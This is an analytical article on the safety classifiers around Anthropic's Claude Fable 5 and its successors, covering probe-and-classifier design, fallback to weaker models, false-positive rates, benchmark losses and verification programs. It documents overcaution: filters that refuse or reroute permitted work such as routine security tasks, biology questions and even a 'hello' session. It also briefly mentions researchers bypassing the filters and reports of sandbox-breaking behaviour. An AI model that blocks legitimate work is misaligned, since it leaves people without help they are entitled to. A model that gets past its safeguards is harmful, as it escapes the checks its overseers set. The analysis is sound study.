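If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This one reads the request and the answer together. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless until one sees that the user told the model to use the phrase as code for chemical reagents. The final score combines both checks:

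$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe can raise many false alarms because each one only uses some computation rather than causing a refusal. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The probe alone would have served scientists worse, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

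The 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things, although Anthropic describes the change between them as an 87% drop. The 2025 figure, 0.38%, is the increase in refusals over an unfiltered model, while the 2026 figure, 0.05%, is the share of all traffic that the system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also report production-traffic figures that allow a closer comparison.

| System | Traffic refused | Computation, relative to the old design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
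|---|---|---|---|
| Old design (separate request and answer filters) | 0.073% | 100% | 0.019 |
| One large filter reading the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 0.036% | 28% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and filter combined | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.005 |

On these figures, refusals fell by about a third, though the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The largest improvement was in computation. Security also seems to have improved, but the last security figure is based on a single vulnerability, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

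The 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment", which normally means that the filter scored live traffic without blocking any of it. The figure includes any harmful requests the system flagged, so the rate for harmless requests could be a little lower. It is also an average over all users of the model, most of whom were not asking about pathogens or nerve agents.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast first classifier checks whether a text is about biology. Cunningham and colleagues describe it but give no error rate to compare with Anthropic's.

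### One model with and without certain filters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which allow a more revealing comparison because they run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 (a fallback), and the user got a notice. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with the cybersecurity filters lifted.

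Because the weights are the same, any difference between the two must come from the filters. But those weights had already been through alignment training. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model was trained to decline dangerous requests and that the filters are a further layer. So, as with Apple's adapters, the comparison leaves out any capability lost in that training, and it doesn't test filters on a model that has only been pretrained.

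A later release has a clear example of such a hidden loss. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited gains in some skills that could speed up AI research, such as writing faster code for AI chips. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both have that limit, so they would score the same on those skills, and comparing them would show no alignment tax.

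At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions its performance was "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. The loss on the rest depends on how good the weaker model is. If a filter flags a share $q$ of the tasks in a test, the loss in the overall score is

$$q\,(A_{\text{main}} - A_{\text{fallback}})$$

where each $A$ is a model's accuracy on the flagged tasks. Refusing outright is the same as setting $A_{\text{fallback}}$ to zero.

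Outside testers soon found out how much the fallback matters, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results. Vals AI, which tests models on work-related tasks, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
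| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely moved, while the science score fell by almost 38 points, so the filters must have flagged at least that share of the science questions. A developer using Anthropic's programming interface (API) would have got the lower score by default, because a flagged request there produces a refusal unless the developer sets up a fallback.

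Neither column contains the unfiltered model's score, because outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* provided the closest thing to a direct measurement in September, with results for both versions of the next release on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks that the cybersecurity filters flagged.

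In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity filters acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the gap is real, the filters must have flagged at least 5% of the tasks, because each fallback can lose at most the task it affects. The gap is more than half of the newer model's unfiltered lead of 8.6 points over Claude Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Some of the gap could be chance, since the standard error on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test, was about four points per model.

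### Five months of adjustments

The filters changed repeatedly after launch. Anthropic did not at first tell users that it also restricted Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. It made these limits visible within days, after complaints. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be more robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined the filters.

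The hidden limits also weaken the comparison of sessions at launch. If they could reduce the model's performance without notifying the user, a session with no visible fallback may still have had reduced performance.

On June 12, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's filters and get the model to identify software vulnerabilities. When the model returned on July 1, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

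This probably didn't add much safety. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, which now received the blocked requests. The company deliberately sets its filters to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. For Fable 5 it made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch.

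Users noticed a decline in performance in July and blamed the model. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports a drop of about ten points since June on one coding benchmark, mostly on tasks involving monitoring software. This figure is secondhand, but it fits Anthropic's warning about debugging.

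In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. In its tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly reached Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

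It isn't quite clear what the 85% covers. The August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks in general, while Anthropic's September announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, professional biologists saw a much smaller improvement.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. That part doesn't necessarily mean the filters got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. According to Anthropic's system card for the release, the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

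Help Net Security reports that blocks fell by about another 55% in early testing of Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all blocks, roughly three-quarters of the blocks before the drop were about cybersecurity. Anthropic considers the new filters as robust as the old ones.

The September cut in cybersecurity interventions is an average per Claude Code session, while the November cut counts blocks across three products. The two therefore can't simply be multiplied to conclude that Fable 5.2 has 16% of the interventions that Fable 5 had in the summer. Both figures are also relative falls, so they don't show how likely a harmless request is to be flagged today.

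### What an average hides

The "under 5% of sessions" from June doesn't give that chance either. A session counts once however many requests it contains. If each request has an independent probability $p$ of being flagged, the probability that a session of $n$ requests has at least one fallback is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A 5% session rate means $p$ is 5% if every session has one request, but only about 0.02% if every session has 300. A filter with a rate of 0.05% per request would interrupt about 14% of sessions with 300 requests. cozypet's *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes this objection on behalf of people who run agents, whose sessions can include hundreds of steps over several hours. Anthropic sells Fable 5 for this kind of work.

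According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a fallback can also affect later answers, because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then, it may fall back again if the flagged text remains. The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious.

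The average is also misleading because the losses fall on a few professions. Suppose biologists and security staff account for 3% of sessions, and 90% of those sessions have a fallback. If the rate for everyone else is 2.4%, the overall average is still about 5%. These numbers are invented, but tests suggest a similar pattern. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, while Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on only about 8% of its general tasks.

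Reports from security staff are consistent with this. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. CovertSwarm, a security firm that had been trying out the model, wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for people in its field "that 5% is the job".

Some complaints had nothing to do with dangerous subjects. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes bug reports about a session that contained only the word "hello!" and about a security architect's résumé. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. Such reports can't be used to estimate how often the filters misfire, since people rarely write in about requests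 that worked. The interventions did matter commercially. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The term "false positive" can also be confusing. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 uses it for blocked requests that the filter isn't intended to block. If a harmless vaccine researcher asks about growing a virus, blocking the question isn't a false positive, because the filter is meant to block it. The researcher still gets a weaker model, and Anthropic could eliminate false positives without reducing this loss.

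The researcher may also have to pay for a blocked request. As of September, Anthropic charged for requests blocked by its biology, distillation and AI-development filters, even if the model had produced no output. The charge was meant to discourage coordinated attacks. Anthropic didn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, and explained that false positives were rarest in the categories it charged for.

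### Access programs and stored data

Anthropic offers these professions the same model with fewer filters. They can apply through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. An approved laboratory regains most of the lost capability without anyone having to train a second model.

But access took time and wasn't open to everyone. In June, Mythos 5 was available only to existing partners, with a program for biologists promised for later. In September, the life sciences program had just enrolled its first participants, and only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described both programs as recently expanded. Some companies can avoid applying, because enterprise customers outside the cyber program can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos and scans code for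 vulnerabilities. A student or an independent researcher may not have that option.

The filters also reduced customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. It uses the data to find attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives, and it promised not to train new models on the data. Capability scores don't measure this loss of privacy, but it kept some people from using the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

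In September the company announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, has the customer do any human review there. The system was still in private beta in November. Eligible customers can use the models with no data retention until they adopt the system, but the 30-day rule still applies to everyone else.
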